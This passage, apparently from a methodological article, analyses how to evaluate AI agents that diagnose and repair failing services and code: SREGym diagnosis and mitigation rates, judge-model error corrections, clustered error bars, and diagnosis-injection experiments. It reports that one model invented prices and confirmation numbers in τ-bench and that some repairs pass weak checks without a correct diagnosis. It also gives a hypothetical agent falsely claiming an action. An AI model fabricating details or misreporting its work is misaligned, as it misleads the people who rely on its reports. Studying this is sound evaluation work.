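| Codex (GPT-5.4) | No | 189 | 172 | 144 | 28 | 0.762 | 0.346 | 16% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | Yes | 160 | 167 | 124 | 43 | 0.775 | 0.391 | 26% |

Across all eight configurations, 370 of the 1,348 working repairs (27%) came with a wrong diagnosis. If the verdicts are right, fewer than 370 were accidental, because some agents corrected themselves later, as in run 5.

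Repairs succeeded more often after a correct diagnosis in every configuration, by 25 to 46 percentage points. This doesn't show that the diagnosis made the repairs succeed, since some problems may be easier both to diagnose and to fix.

A correct diagnosis led to a working repair in 68% to 89% of cases, but this rate depends heavily on the benchmark. On the fast-moving SRE-Marathon, the top-scoring method that Tian and colleagues tested diagnosed 49.1% of faults and repaired 1.7%, so at most about 3.5% of the faults it diagnosed correctly were also repaired, which is P(*M* | *D*).

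### A low rate can go with a high share

Among the undisturbed configurations, Stratus with Kimi K2.5 was the least likely to fix the failure when its diagnosis was wrong, with a P(*M* | ¬*D*) of 0.217. But 32% of its successful fixes came with a wrong diagnosis, the highest undiagnosed share.

Stratus with Kimi misdiagnosed 161 runs and repaired 35 of them. It also had only 74 successes with a correct diagnosis, so those 35 make up about a third of the total. Claude Code misdiagnosed just 74 runs and repaired 40, a much higher rate, but had 164 diagnosed successes alongside them. Bayes' rule gives the general relation:

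P(¬*D* | *M*) = P(*M* | ¬*D*) · P(¬*D*) / P(*M*).

For Stratus with Kimi this is 0.217 · 0.596 / 0.404 = 0.32, and for Claude Code it is 0.541 · 0.274 / 0.756 = 0.20. An agent can therefore have a high undiagnosed share either because it often fixes the failure in runs it misdiagnoses or because it misdiagnoses many runs.

P(*M* | ¬*D*) better suits a developer who wants to know how an agent copes after a wrong start. A high value isn't necessarily bad, since it also counts cases where the agent noticed its mistake. The undiagnosed share matters more to an engineer who finds a service working again and must decide whether to believe the agent's explanation. For undisturbed Stratus with Kimi, the engineer can expect about one in three of those explanations to be wrong, if real incidents resemble SREGym's problems.

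### Disturbances that the outcome check misses

The undiagnosed share rose under disturbance for all four pairs. Claude Code shows most clearly why this matters. Under disturbance, its correct diagnoses fell from 196 to 169 and its undiagnosed successes rose from 40 to 61, but the number of runs in which it repaired the system barely changed, from 204 to 206. An evaluator who looked only at repairs would conclude that the disturbances did no harm.

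Clark and colleagues write that mitigation held up better than diagnosis under the disturbances, which is true for three of the four pairs. The exception is Stratus with Sonnet, whose mitigation rate fell by 17.4 points while its diagnosis rate fell by 10.0. Clark and colleagues report that this agent often ran out of time in the disturbed runs, which would stop a repair even when the diagnosis was right.

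### How the headline score changes the ranking

The joint success rate ranks the agents differently from the mitigation rate:

| Agent | Mitigation, undisturbed | Joint, undisturbed | Mitigation, disturbed | Joint, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | **78.5%** | 54.8% | 61.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 75.6% | **60.7%** | **76.3%** | **53.7%** |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 63.7% | 53.3% | 61.9% | 45.9% |
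| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 40.4% | 27.4% | 41.9% | 26.7% |

Without disturbances, Stratus with Sonnet leads on mitigation and Claude Code leads on joint success. Clark and colleagues attribute Stratus's high mitigation rate to the way it undoes a failed repair and tries again. Retrying after a wrong diagnosis can raise the mitigation rate but not the joint success rate.

Codex gains even more from the change of score. It trails Stratus with Sonnet by 14.8 points on mitigation but by only 1.5 points, or four runs, on joint success. The joint rate is the product of two of the figures above:

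joint success rate = P(*D*) · P(*M* | *D*).

Stratus with Sonnet has a joint rate of 0.615 · 0.892 = 0.548, and Codex has 0.700 · 0.762 = 0.533. The rates are almost equal, but the agents have different weaknesses. Codex diagnosed more failures correctly but failed to repair nearly a quarter of those, while Stratus diagnosed fewer correctly but repaired about 89% of them. A developer who saw only the joint rate wouldn't know whether to work on diagnosis or repair.

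Cost may also affect the choice. Claude Code used about 1.47 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per undisturbed run, while Stratus with Sonnet used 812,000. Claude Code's 5.9-point lead on joint success may not justify the extra tokens for an operator who mainly wants services back quickly and cheaply.

### Discounting successes that break procedure

Other evaluators withhold credit from a success if the agent broke the rules on the way. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) does this with the benchmark τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and an online retailer. The original benchmark mainly checks the outcome, such as whether the right booking ends up in the database.

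Cao and colleagues keep a success only if the agent also met six conditions. Its actions had to follow company policy, its statements about the policy had to be accurate, and it had to report retrieved data correctly. It also had to have done what it told the customer it had done, respected the customer's wishes, and answered every direct question. Each condition scores 1 or 0, and

gated success = success · *c*₁ · *c*₂ · *c*₃ · *c*₄ · *c*₅ · *c*₆,

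so one violation reduces the score for that run to zero. The joint success rate works the same way with a single condition, the correct diagnosis. The last column below is a recalculation from the rounded rates.

| Model | Domain | Success rate | Gated success rate | Successes with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Retail | 79% | 58% | 27% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 60% | 44% | 27% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Retail | 61% | 27% | 56% |
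| Kimi-K2-Thinking | Airline | 48% | 30% | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Retail | 68% | 16% | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | Airline | 40% | 9% | 78% |

In the retail domain, Mistral-Large-3 beats Kimi-K2-Thinking on plain success, 68% to 61%, but loses on gated success, 16% to 27%. Mistral invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details, among other things.

These shares aren't comparable with SREGym's 16% to 36%, which look far better, because six conditions give an agent more chances to fail than one does. If an agent met each condition 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would still lose 26% of its successes. Cao and colleagues also treat all violations as equally serious and suggest weighting them by risk in future.

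GPT-5 judged the conditions. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that GPT-5 rejected and agreed with about 94% to 95% of the verdicts, depending on the agent's model. This check can't reveal violations that GPT-5 missed, which is a concern because GPT-5 was also one of the agents and had the fewest recorded violations.

An agent can follow procedure without understanding the problem. If the agent in run 2 of the shop example is allowed to roll back, quotes the memory readings accurately and tells the owner exactly what it did, it could pass this kind of gate while blaming the wrong fault. The agent in run 1 would fail the gate if it restored PAYMENT_ADDR and then falsely claimed to have placed a test order, but its repair would still be a diagnosed success. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect faulty reasoning behind a correct result.

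In their reading, they also found runs that passed by accident because of the benchmark. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried it out.

### Error bars when runs share problems

Clark and colleagues report no error bars. The usual formula for a 95% interval would make their results look too precise, because it assumes that all 270 runs are independent when there are three runs on each problem. If an agent doesn't know how a failing disk behaves, it will probably misdiagnose that problem in all three runs, so the second and third runs add little information about how it would do on other problems.

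A standard correction multiplies the variance by a factor that depends on how alike the runs are:

standard error = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* · [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] ).

Here *p* is the success rate, *n* the number of runs and *m* the number of runs per problem. The correlation *ρ* is 0 if runs on the same problem are no more alike in outcome than runs on different problems, and 1 if runs on the same problem always have the same outcome. The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of *p*.

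The margin of error for the 78.5% mitigation rate of Stratus with Sonnet is 4.9 points if *ρ* is 0, 6.9 points if it is 0.5, and 8.5 points if it is 1. When *ρ* is 1, the 270 runs give no more precision than 90 independent runs would.

*Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the extreme case. It tested a diagnosis program five times on each of 21 SREGym faults. Fixed code collects the evidence, and Jev, a model that chooses among supplied answers, picks the likely cause. The program passed 80 of 105 attempts, or 76.2%. All five attempts passed for 16 faults, and all five failed for the other five. Treating the 105 attempts as independent gives an interval of roughly 68% to 84%, but counting only 21 independent results, one per fault, widens it to about 58% to 94%. An agent that chooses its own commands would probably vary more from run to run, so its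 *ρ* should be lower.

In SREGym, Claude Code leads Stratus with Sonnet by 16 runs, or 5.9 points, in the undisturbed joint success rate, with a margin of error of 8.3 points even if all runs are independent. Stratus leads on mitigation by eight runs, or 3.0 points, with a margin of 7.1. The two scores rank the agents differently in this experiment, but neither lead is large enough to establish which agent would do better on a new set of similar problems.

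The difference between their undiagnosed shares, 30% and 20%, is better supported but still uncertain. It is 10.6 points before rounding, with a margin of 8.2 points if runs are independent and about 14 if runs at the same problem always agree. By contrast, the gap between P(*M* | *D*) and P(*M* | ¬*D*) stays above zero in all eight configurations even if the margins are widened by a factor of √3, the most that the correction allows with three runs per problem.

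These are rough calculations because they use only totals. With the full records, an evaluator could do better by resampling problems:

1. Draw 90 problems at random from the 90, allowing repeats, and keep all three runs of each one drawn.
2. Recalculate the measure, such as P(¬*D* | *M*), from those runs.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

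To compare two agents, the evaluator would use the same draw for both and record the difference each time. Because both agents faced the same problems, this often narrows the interval. Clark and colleagues publish how many of the three runs were joint successes for each problem, so anyone can make this comparison for the joint rate. Comparing the conditional measures also requires the separate diagnosis and repair verdicts for each run.

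Running each problem more times reduces the margin of error only up to a point. If *ρ* is 0.5, going from three runs to thirty on the same 90 problems reduces the margin on that 78.5% rate only from 6.9 to 6.1 percentage points. Running 270 different problems once each would reduce it to 4.9 points with the same total number of runs as the three-run design.

Resampling doesn't account for mistakes by the judge model, which disagreed with a human expert on 5 of 100 diagnoses. Without disturbances, 28 of Codex's 172 successful runs (16%) were judged to lack a correct diagnosis. The true share would be about 11% if the judge had wrongly rejected correct diagnoses in 5% of those 172 runs, and about 21% if it had wrongly accepted incorrect ones in as many.

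### Results from later models

Newer models do much better on SREGym-Lite, a smaller selection of SREGym's faults. In *Introducing Devin Oncall*, Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected each model's best joint success rate on a 17-fault version as of October 2026. They ran the tests of Devin Oncall, their own company's product, and took the other scores from SREGym's public leaderboard.

| Model | Agent | Joint success rate |
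|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | CloudThinker | 76.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Devin Oncall | 85.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Devin Oncall | 94.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Devin Oncall | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Devin Oncall | 100% |

CloudThinker also reached 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The agents differ from row to row, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the model. The scores cover 17 selected faults, so they aren't comparable to the 60.7% that Claude Code achieved on all 90 problems.

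When the joint success rate is 100%, every run had a correct diagnosis and a working repair, so P(*M* | *D*) is 1 and the undiagnosed share is 0. P(*M* | ¬*D*) is undefined because there were no wrong diagnoses, so these results don't show what the agents would do after misdiagnosing a failure. The agents could also still fail on other problems, since a perfect score on 17 independent faults is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true rate as low as about 80%. For the models below 100%, the joint rate alone doesn't show how many of the remaining runs succeeded without a correct diagnosis.

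*Exo* (2026) describes an agent that builds its own tools as it works. After practicing on 21 SREGym incidents, the agent faced 20 new ones with the same families of fault in different applications. Median diagnosis time fell from 81 to 53 seconds and average model cost fell from $0.89 to $0.58 per incident, while correctness stayed about the same. Much of the saving came from a tool the agent uses at the start of each investigation. It gathers unhealthy pods, unusual changes and suspicious log lines in one step.

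## Interpret successes that follow a wrong diagnosis

Without disturbances, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdiagnosed the failure in 104 SREGym runs but still repaired it in 64 of them. Some of these repairs may not have been luck. Clark and colleagues don't count in how many runs the agent got lucky, as in run 2, and in how many it corrected itself, as in run 5. A run can also belong to this group for at least three other reasons.

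### Five explanations and the records that reveal them

| Explanation | In the shop example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A generic action fitted the symptom | Run 2: the agent blames memory and rolls back the latest change. | The command log shows that a restart, rollback or added capacity restored service, and nothing the agent wrote before that points to the fault. |
| The agent corrected itself later | Run 5: the agent blames memory, sees orders still fail, finds the missing variable and restores it. | Tool results with timestamps show that the agent saw the fault before the change that worked. A diagnosis stated just before that change is better still. |
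| A partly right diagnosis was enough | The agent believes that payment has moved and that checkout still has the old address. It sets PAYMENT_ADDR to payment's current address. | The judge's answers to the nine questions, compared with the change that worked, show that the agent acted on the part it had right. |
| The judge made a mistake | The agent reports that checkout has lost the address of the payment service, and the judge fails the diagnosis. | A person who doesn't know whether the repair worked grades the diagnosis again. |
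| The outcome check was too weak | Run 4: the agent raises the memory limit, and the check tests only whether checkout is running. | A stricter check, under traffic and after a restart, finds the fault still there. |

Of these runs, only run 2 is an accidental success. If the judge misjudged the diagnosis, the run is a diagnosed success, and if the check was too weak, the run may not be a success.

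Partly right diagnoses are hardest to classify. One SREGym problem injects two unrelated faults into a social network application. A wrong port number breaks the service that supplies user IDs, and a scheduling error that users never notice keeps a monitoring component from starting. An agent that reports only the port has explained all the symptoms users see, but the judge may still mark it down for leaving out the scheduling error. The agents that restored metastable systems by correcting one setting and restarting also knew part of the cause.

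Command totals can't show how common generic actions are among these successes. Restarts and other uses of Kubernetes' rollout command accounted for 29% to 40% of the changes Claude Code and Codex made to the system, compared with 8% to 11% for Stratus, which mostly edited settings directly. But an engineer who corrects a setting often has to restart the service to load it, so a restart in the log may be the last step of a targeted repair. The agents also ran about 19 to 28 read-only commands on average before their first change, so they had usually inspected the system first, even if they drew the wrong conclusion.

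### What Stratus's retries show

Self-correction should be visible in the number of attempts. Stratus undoes a failed repair and tries another plan, and its original version allows up to nine retries. Clark and colleagues report the average number of attempts and of read-only commands during mitigation, split by whether the initial diagnosis was correct. They have no such figures for Claude Code or Codex.

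| Stratus with | Disturbed | Attempts after a correct diagnosis | Attempts after a wrong one | Reads after a correct diagnosis | Reads after a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | No | 1.88 | 3.82 | 17.3 | 66.2 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Yes | 1.55 | 1.61 | 13.2 | 21.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | 1.79 | 1.90 | 19.3 | 26.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Yes | 1.56 | 1.51 | 16.4 | 21.2 |

Undisturbed Stratus with Sonnet fits the self-correction explanation well. After a wrong diagnosis, it made twice as many attempts and nearly four times as many reads, or about 17 reads per attempt instead of 9. An agent that was just trying actions in turn would have had less reason to read more per attempt.

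However, these averages include the 40 misdiagnosed runs in which the repair failed. At 3.82 attempts each, the 104 runs contain roughly 397 attempts. If all 64 successful runs had needed only one attempt, the 40 failed runs would have averaged about 8.3, which is within a limit of nine retries. That split is unlikely, but it is consistent with the published figures. Separate counts for successful and failed runs would show how many attempts the successes took.

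The other three rows show almost no extra attempts after a wrong diagnosis. Stratus with Sonnet still repaired 44% of its misdiagnosed runs under disturbance, so it could succeed without many retries. It often ran out of time in these runs, which may have cut some retries short. An agent can also correct itself within a single attempt by reading checkout's configuration before it changes anything. The number of reads rose after a wrong diagnosis in all four rows, so the lack of extra attempts is only weak evidence against self-correction.

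A high number of attempts doesn't prove self-correction either. In the original Stratus experiments, Chen and colleagues found that the agent solved 9 of 13 AIOpsLab problems with GPT-4o, but only 2 when limited to one attempt. They read the records and concluded that Stratus had addressed the root cause or the condition that triggered the failure in the problems it solved. On ITBench, the same cycle of undoing and retrying led to the eight successes by restart. An evaluator who counted only attempts could not distinguish those fixes from the restarts.

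### Difficult problems can create the whole gap

In SREGym, repairs succeeded 25 to 46 percentage points more often after a correct diagnosis. Clark and colleagues take this as evidence that "diagnosis is helpful in guiding the agent". They may well be right, but a gap this large can also appear when diagnosis doesn't affect the repair.

Suppose an agent does 100 runs on easy problems and 100 on hard ones. It diagnoses the fault correctly in 80 of the easy runs and 20 of the hard ones. Its repairs succeed in 90% of easy runs and 30% of hard runs, whether or not the diagnosis is correct.

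| | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Easy problems | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Hard problems | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All problems | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

The gap of 36 points arises only because most correctly diagnosed runs are at easy problems and most misdiagnosed runs are at hard ones.

The same effect can distort any score that covers only some of an agent's runs. *AgentLens* (Sahoo, Mittal et al., 2026) rated how methodically coding agents had worked in the runs that passed their tests. GPT-4o had the lowest pass rate of eight models but the third-highest rating. Solving mainly easy tasks could have raised its rating, but the models ranked in the same order on the 22 tasks that all eight had solved, so differences in which tasks each model had solved did not explain the ranking in this data.

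### SREGym's results by type of problem

SREGym's 90 problems fall into three types. Clark and colleagues took 34 from AIOpsLab and ITBench. Another 43 resemble those but affect different applications or components. The remaining 13 involve faults and kinds of failure that the older benchmarks lack, such as failing disks and metastable failures. The table shows the undisturbed results, recalculated from the percentages published for each type, with the undiagnosed share in the last column.

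| Type | Agent | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Undiagnosed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From older benchmarks | Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | 65 of 72 (90%) | 20 of 30 (67%) | 24% |
| | Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 28 of 43 (65%) | 19 of 59 (32%) | 40% |
| | Claude Code | 62 of 76 (82%) | 11 of 26 (42%) | 15% |
| | Codex | 59 of 78 (76%) | 9 of 24 (38%) | 13% |
| Similar to those | Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | 76 of 81 (94%) | 28 of 48 (58%) | 27% |
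| | Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 42 of 60 (70%) | 15 of 69 (22%) | 26% |
| | Claude Code | 91 of 105 (87%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 11% |
| | Codex | 79 of 101 (78%) | 9 of 28 (32%) | 10% |
| New failures | Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | 7 of 13 (54%) | 16 of 26 (62%) | 70% |
| | Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 33 (3%) | 20% |
| | Claude Code | 11 of 15 (73%) | 18 of 24 (75%) | 62% |
| | Codex | 6 of 10 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) | 63% |

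On the 77 problems that come from older benchmarks or resemble them, every agent did 24 to 48 points better after a correct diagnosis. On the 13 new failures, Claude Code succeeded about equally often whether or not its diagnosis was correct, and 18 of its 29 successes were undiagnosed. Those 18 are nearly half of its 40 undiagnosed successes, although the new failures make up only 14% of the benchmark. Sahoo and colleagues found a similar concentration in code repair, where ten of 47 tasks produced 63% of the passing runs they rated as poorly conducted.

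It would be tempting to conclude that a diagnosis doesn't matter for unusual failures, but the counts are far too small. The margin of error on the difference between 11 of 15 and 18 of 24 is about 28 points even if all 39 runs are independent, and they cover only 13 problems. The same problems gave a different picture when Clark and colleagues added disturbances:

| New failures, disturbed | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Undiagnosed share |
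|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus (Sonnet 4.6) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 8 of 31 (26%) | 67% |
| Stratus (Kimi K2.5) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 4 of 32 (13%) | 44% |
| Claude Code | 19 of 20 (95%) | 11 of 19 (58%) | 37% |
| Codex | 7 of 11 (64%) | 4 of 28 (14%) | 36% |

With disturbances, Claude Code now did 37 points better after a correct diagnosis than after a wrong one. It also diagnosed more of these runs correctly than it had without disturbances (20 versus 15), although disturbances should make diagnosis harder. Chance is the most likely reason for at least some of this change. On the other two types, every agent still did better after a correct diagnosis under disturbance, by 13 to 49 points.

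The results by type also allow a partial test of whether difficulty explains the overall gap. An evaluator can calculate the gap within each type and average the three gaps with these weights:

weight = (correctly diagnosed runs · misdiagnosed runs) / all runs of that type.

Types with many runs of both kinds get more weight. Claude Code's undisturbed gaps for the three types are 39, 41 and −2 points, with weights of 19.4, 19.5 and 9.2, so the weighted average is 32 points, compared with an overall gap of 30. The same calculation lowers the gap from 28 to 25 points for Stratus with Sonnet, from 46 to 43 for Stratus with Kimi, and from 42 to 40 for Codex. Differences between the three types therefore explain very little of the gap.

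Difficulty creates a gap only if the problems that are hard to diagnose are also hard to repair. For Claude Code, the new failures were much harder to diagnose than the problems from older benchmarks, but no harder to repair. It repaired 74% of the new failures and 72% of the older problems. The other three agents repaired a smaller share of the new failures than of the older problems. But each type mixes easy and hard problems, so difficulty could still explain much of the gap within a type.

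### Correct for the judge's mistakes

Some undiagnosed successes are only grading errors. If an evaluator knows how often the judge errs, a standard correction gives the likely number of correct diagnoses. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for judge models:

correct diagnoses = (accepted − (1 − *c*) · *n*) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

Here *n* is the number of runs and *accepted* is the number of diagnoses the judge accepted. The *sensitivity* *s* is the share of correct diagnoses that the judge accepts, and the *specificity* *c* is the share of wrong diagnoses that it rejects.

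Suppose the judge rejects 5% of correct diagnoses and never accepts a wrong one, so *s* = 0.95 and *c* = 1. In the undisturbed runs of Stratus with Sonnet, the judge accepted 148 diagnoses among the 212 successful repairs and 18 among the 58 failed ones. Applying the correction to each group gives:

- Successful repairs: 148 / 0.95 = 155.8 correct diagnoses, which leaves 56.2 wrong ones.
- Failed repairs: 18 / 0.95 = 18.9 correct diagnoses, which leaves 39.1 wrong ones.

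The rate of success after a wrong diagnosis falls from 0.615 to 56.2 / (56.2 + 39.1) = 0.59, and the undiagnosed share falls from 30% to 27%. The judge had labeled some diagnosed runs as misdiagnosed, and these succeeded more often than the rest, so the true gap between the two groups would be slightly larger than the published one.

If the judge instead accepts 5% of wrong diagnoses and rejects no correct ones, the undiagnosed share rises from 30% to 32%. If these errors are random, the rate of success after a wrong diagnosis stays at 0.615, because the runs still counted as misdiagnosed are all misdiagnosed and succeed as often as the ones the judge missed.

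Both calculations assume that the judge errs equally often whether or not the repair worked. The 5% is only an illustration. The judge disagreed with the human expert on 5 of 100 diagnoses, and the published agreement figures suggest that roughly half of the 100 were correct. If all five disagreements were correct diagnoses that the judge rejected, it would have rejected about 10% of the correct diagnoses, and the rate would fall to about 0.56. Judge error alone is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 64 undiagnosed successes, unless the judge did much worse on the full set of runs than on the sample.

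The judge may do worse on some kinds of problem. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the same correction to a judge that matched recommended items to a catalog. The judge's error rate was 2% for the film catalog MovieLens but 22% for Amazon, so a single pooled rate would have been misleading. For MovieLens, there were only three human-labeled examples of items missing from the catalog, too few to estimate the judge's specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* + *c* is close to 1, which means that the judge does little better than chance. It also notes that an evaluator who reuses one calibration for several models assumes that the judge has the same error rates for all of them.

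For SREGym, an expert would have to grade enough correct and incorrect diagnoses from each agent, including some on the new failures, to estimate the judge's error rates. The error bars should then include the uncertainty in those rates. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a study of 82 scientific papers. The researchers resampled whole papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's sensitivity and specificity and recalculating the corrected rate. An SREGym evaluator could do the same, resampling problems instead of papers.

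### Compare runs of the same problem

The most direct way to remove the effect of difficulty is to compare runs of the same problem. Here is an invented example with five problems and three runs of each:

| Problem | Repaired after a correct diagnosis | Repaired after a wrong diagnosis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | No such runs | Cannot be calculated |
| B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 100 points |
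| C | 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 50 points |
| D | 1 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 0 points |
| E | No such runs | 0 of 3 | Cannot be calculated |

Pooling all the runs gives 7 of 7 against 3 of 8, a gap of 62.5 points. The easy problem A and the hard problem E widen this gap without showing whether diagnosis helps. The average difference over B, C and D is 50 points. With three runs per problem, all problems with both kinds of run get equal weight. With other numbers of runs, the evaluator can use the weights from the comparison by type, treating each problem as a type.

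This comparison uses only problems on which the agent's diagnosis was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. If an agent diagnoses a problem correctly 90% of the time, three runs have a 27% chance of including both a right and a wrong diagnosis, and ten runs have a 65% chance. Extra runs of the same problem are therefore useful here, even though they add little precision to an overall success rate. The comparison also requires the diagnosis and repair verdicts for each run.

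Even two runs of the same problem can differ in more than the diagnosis. A pod crash during one of them might mislead the agent and also leave it less time for the repair. It would then be unclear whether the wrong diagnosis or the lost time affected the outcome. Supplying the agent with a chosen diagnosis removes that doubt.

### Read a sample of the records

The comparison shows whether repairs work more often after a correct diagnosis, but explaining why some work after a wrong one requires reading the records. Two schemes for coding agents offer useful labels. *Failure as a Process* (2026) records what an agent mostly did after its decisive error and whether it explicitly recognized that the run had gone wrong. *FeatureArc* (2026) distinguishes among agents that overlooked an earlier failure, agents that noticed it but left it alone, and agents that fixed it. It also records the strongest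 check the agent ran before stopping, but warns that the agent may have expected the wrong result from that check.

For a service repair, a reader can work through each undiagnosed success in this order and stop at the first explanation that fits:

1. Run a stricter outcome check on the final system, or on a copy with the same changes. If it fails, the original check was too weak.
2. Grade the diagnosis again without looking at the repair. If it is correct, the judge made a mistake.
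3. Look for the true fault in what the agent wrote between its diagnosis and the change that worked. If the agent named it there, it corrected itself.
4. Compare that change with the original diagnosis. If the agent acted on a part that was right, a partly right diagnosis was enough.
5. If the change was a restart, a rollback or added capacity, record a generic action. Otherwise, mark the run as unexplained.

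Some unexplained runs will have succeeded through a lucky edit, such as copying in a sample configuration that happens to include PAYMENT_ADDR. In others, the agent may have worked out the fault without writing it down.

Two people should label the records independently and report how often they agree. The records should include some diagnosed successes, and the judge's verdicts should be hidden. If generic actions such as restarts and rollbacks are just as common among the diagnosed successes, they are weak evidence about whether the agent understood the fault.

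The eight SREGym configurations contain 370 undiagnosed successes. A reviewer could estimate each explanation's share to within about 8 percentage points by reading a random sample of 100, though the margin would be somewhat wider because runs of the same problem tend to be alike. For a single agent, the reviewer could read every undiagnosed success. If 20 of the 64 undiagnosed successes of Stratus with Sonnet proved accidental, accidental successes would make up 9% of its 212 working repairs, compared with 30% for all undiagnosed successes.

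## Test by experiment whether the diagnosis produces the fix

Repairs succeed more often after a correct diagnosis, but differences in difficulty between problems could alone produce that pattern. An evaluator can rule this out by having the agent attempt the same problem several times, changing only the diagnosis it receives at the start.

Each version of the test is called an *arm*. Every problem appears in every arm, so no arm has an easier set than another, and

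effect of the diagnosis = average over all problems of (success rate with the diagnosis − success rate without it).

In the invented example where difficulty alone created a gap of 36 points, giving the agent the right diagnosis would not change its success rate on either the easy or the hard problems, so the experiment would correctly show no effect.

### Which arms to include

| Arm | What the agent receives in the shop example | What the arm is for |
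|---|---|---|
| None | Only the alert that orders are failing | Gives the success rate to beat |
| Correct | "Checkout is missing PAYMENT_ADDR." | Shows the effect of the diagnosis |
| Unrelated | The diagnosis of another fault in the same shop, such as a full disk in the product catalog | Shows whether any detailed text would help as much |
| Correct, with parts removed | "The fault is in checkout." | Shows which part of the diagnosis matters |
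| Unchanged repeat | Only the alert, a second time | Shows how much the results vary by chance |

In this design, an agent that can name PAYMENT_ADDR but begins every repair with a rollback would fix the shop equally often in every arm, which would show that its diagnosis doesn't produce the fix.

Evaluators should also record which repair the agent made. Suppose an agent rolls back when it has no diagnosis but restores the variable when it has the correct one. Orders go through both times, so the success rates don't show that the diagnosis changed the repair and preserved the new discount-code field.

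SREGym would suit such an experiment. It already has a written description of each fault for the judge, and Stratus passes its diagnosis to a separate repair agent, so an evaluator could replace the diagnosis before the repair agent receives it. Clark and colleagues' published success rates come from agents working with their own diagnoses. The most detailed experimental evidence comes from code repair.

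### How FORECAST describes a failure

Smytzek, Eberlein and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses*, built a program called FORECAST that compares passing and failing tests and adds what it finds to the bug report. It uses no language model. It works in four steps:

1. Run the failing tests and the passing tests that share code with them. Record which functions ran, which conditions held, how values compared, and where the program set and used each variable.
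2. Merge all the runs into one tree of function calls.
3. At each function that both passing and failing runs reach, find the observation, or combination of observations, that best separates the two. Also note any call that only failing runs make.
4. Discard weak and duplicate observations, keep at most ten, and list them in the order in which they occur.

The result is a *cause chain*. FORECAST scores how well an observation separates failing from passing runs with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

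score = (*a* · *d* − *b* · *c*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*)).

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of failing and passing cases in which the observation holds, and *c* and *d* are the corresponding numbers in which it doesn't. An observation that holds in every failing case and no passing one scores 1.

The researchers illustrate this with a small calculator that adds when it should subtract, so 2 − 3 gives 5. Seven of its tests pass and two fail. One failing test, 2 · (1 − 1), calls the subtraction function from inside a multiplication, which no passing test does. This gives *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 1 and *d* = 7, and a score of 7 / √(1 · 2 · 7 · 8) = 0.66. By default, FORECAST drops observations that score below 0.6 if stronger ones exist, so it keeps this one.

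The finished chain has four links: the program reads a symbol that isn't a plus sign, the function for additions and subtractions returns a value, the multiplication calls the subtraction, and the multiplication then reads its left-hand number. The chain leads to the function that contains the faulty line. It doesn't identify the line itself, because a passing test, 1 − 0, also runs that line and gets the right answer whether the program adds or subtracts.

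### What happened in 6,000 repair attempts

Smytzek and colleagues used SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug reports, or *issues*, from 12 open-source Python projects. An agent resolves an issue if its patch makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Five agents tried every issue with and without the chain, using two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the open-weight Qwen3.5 27B. The table shows the share of issues resolved.

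| Agent | Haiku 4.5, no chain | Haiku 4.5, chain | Qwen3.5, no chain | Qwen3.5, chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | 56.0% | 67.0% | 40.3% | 65.3% |
| SWE-agent | 53.3% | 71.3% | 23.0% | 54.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 59.7% | 70.0% | 44.3% | 64.3% |
| RepairAgent | 44.3% | 89.3% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Agentless | 29.0% | 56.7% | 31.7% | 40.0% |
| **All agents** | **48.5%** | **70.9%** | **31.2%** | **56.1%** |

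Every agent improved with both models, and Qwen3.5 with the chain beat Haiku 4.5 without it. Both models ran without their reasoning modes. A stronger model that can work out more of the failure by itself might gain less from the chain.

Each agent tried the same issues with and without the chain, so the researchers could test the difference using only the issues where the two results disagreed. With Haiku 4.5, mini-SWE-agent resolved 43 issues only with the chain and 10 only without it. If the chain had no effect, each of those 53 issues would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this uneven would occur in fewer than one in 100,000 experiments.

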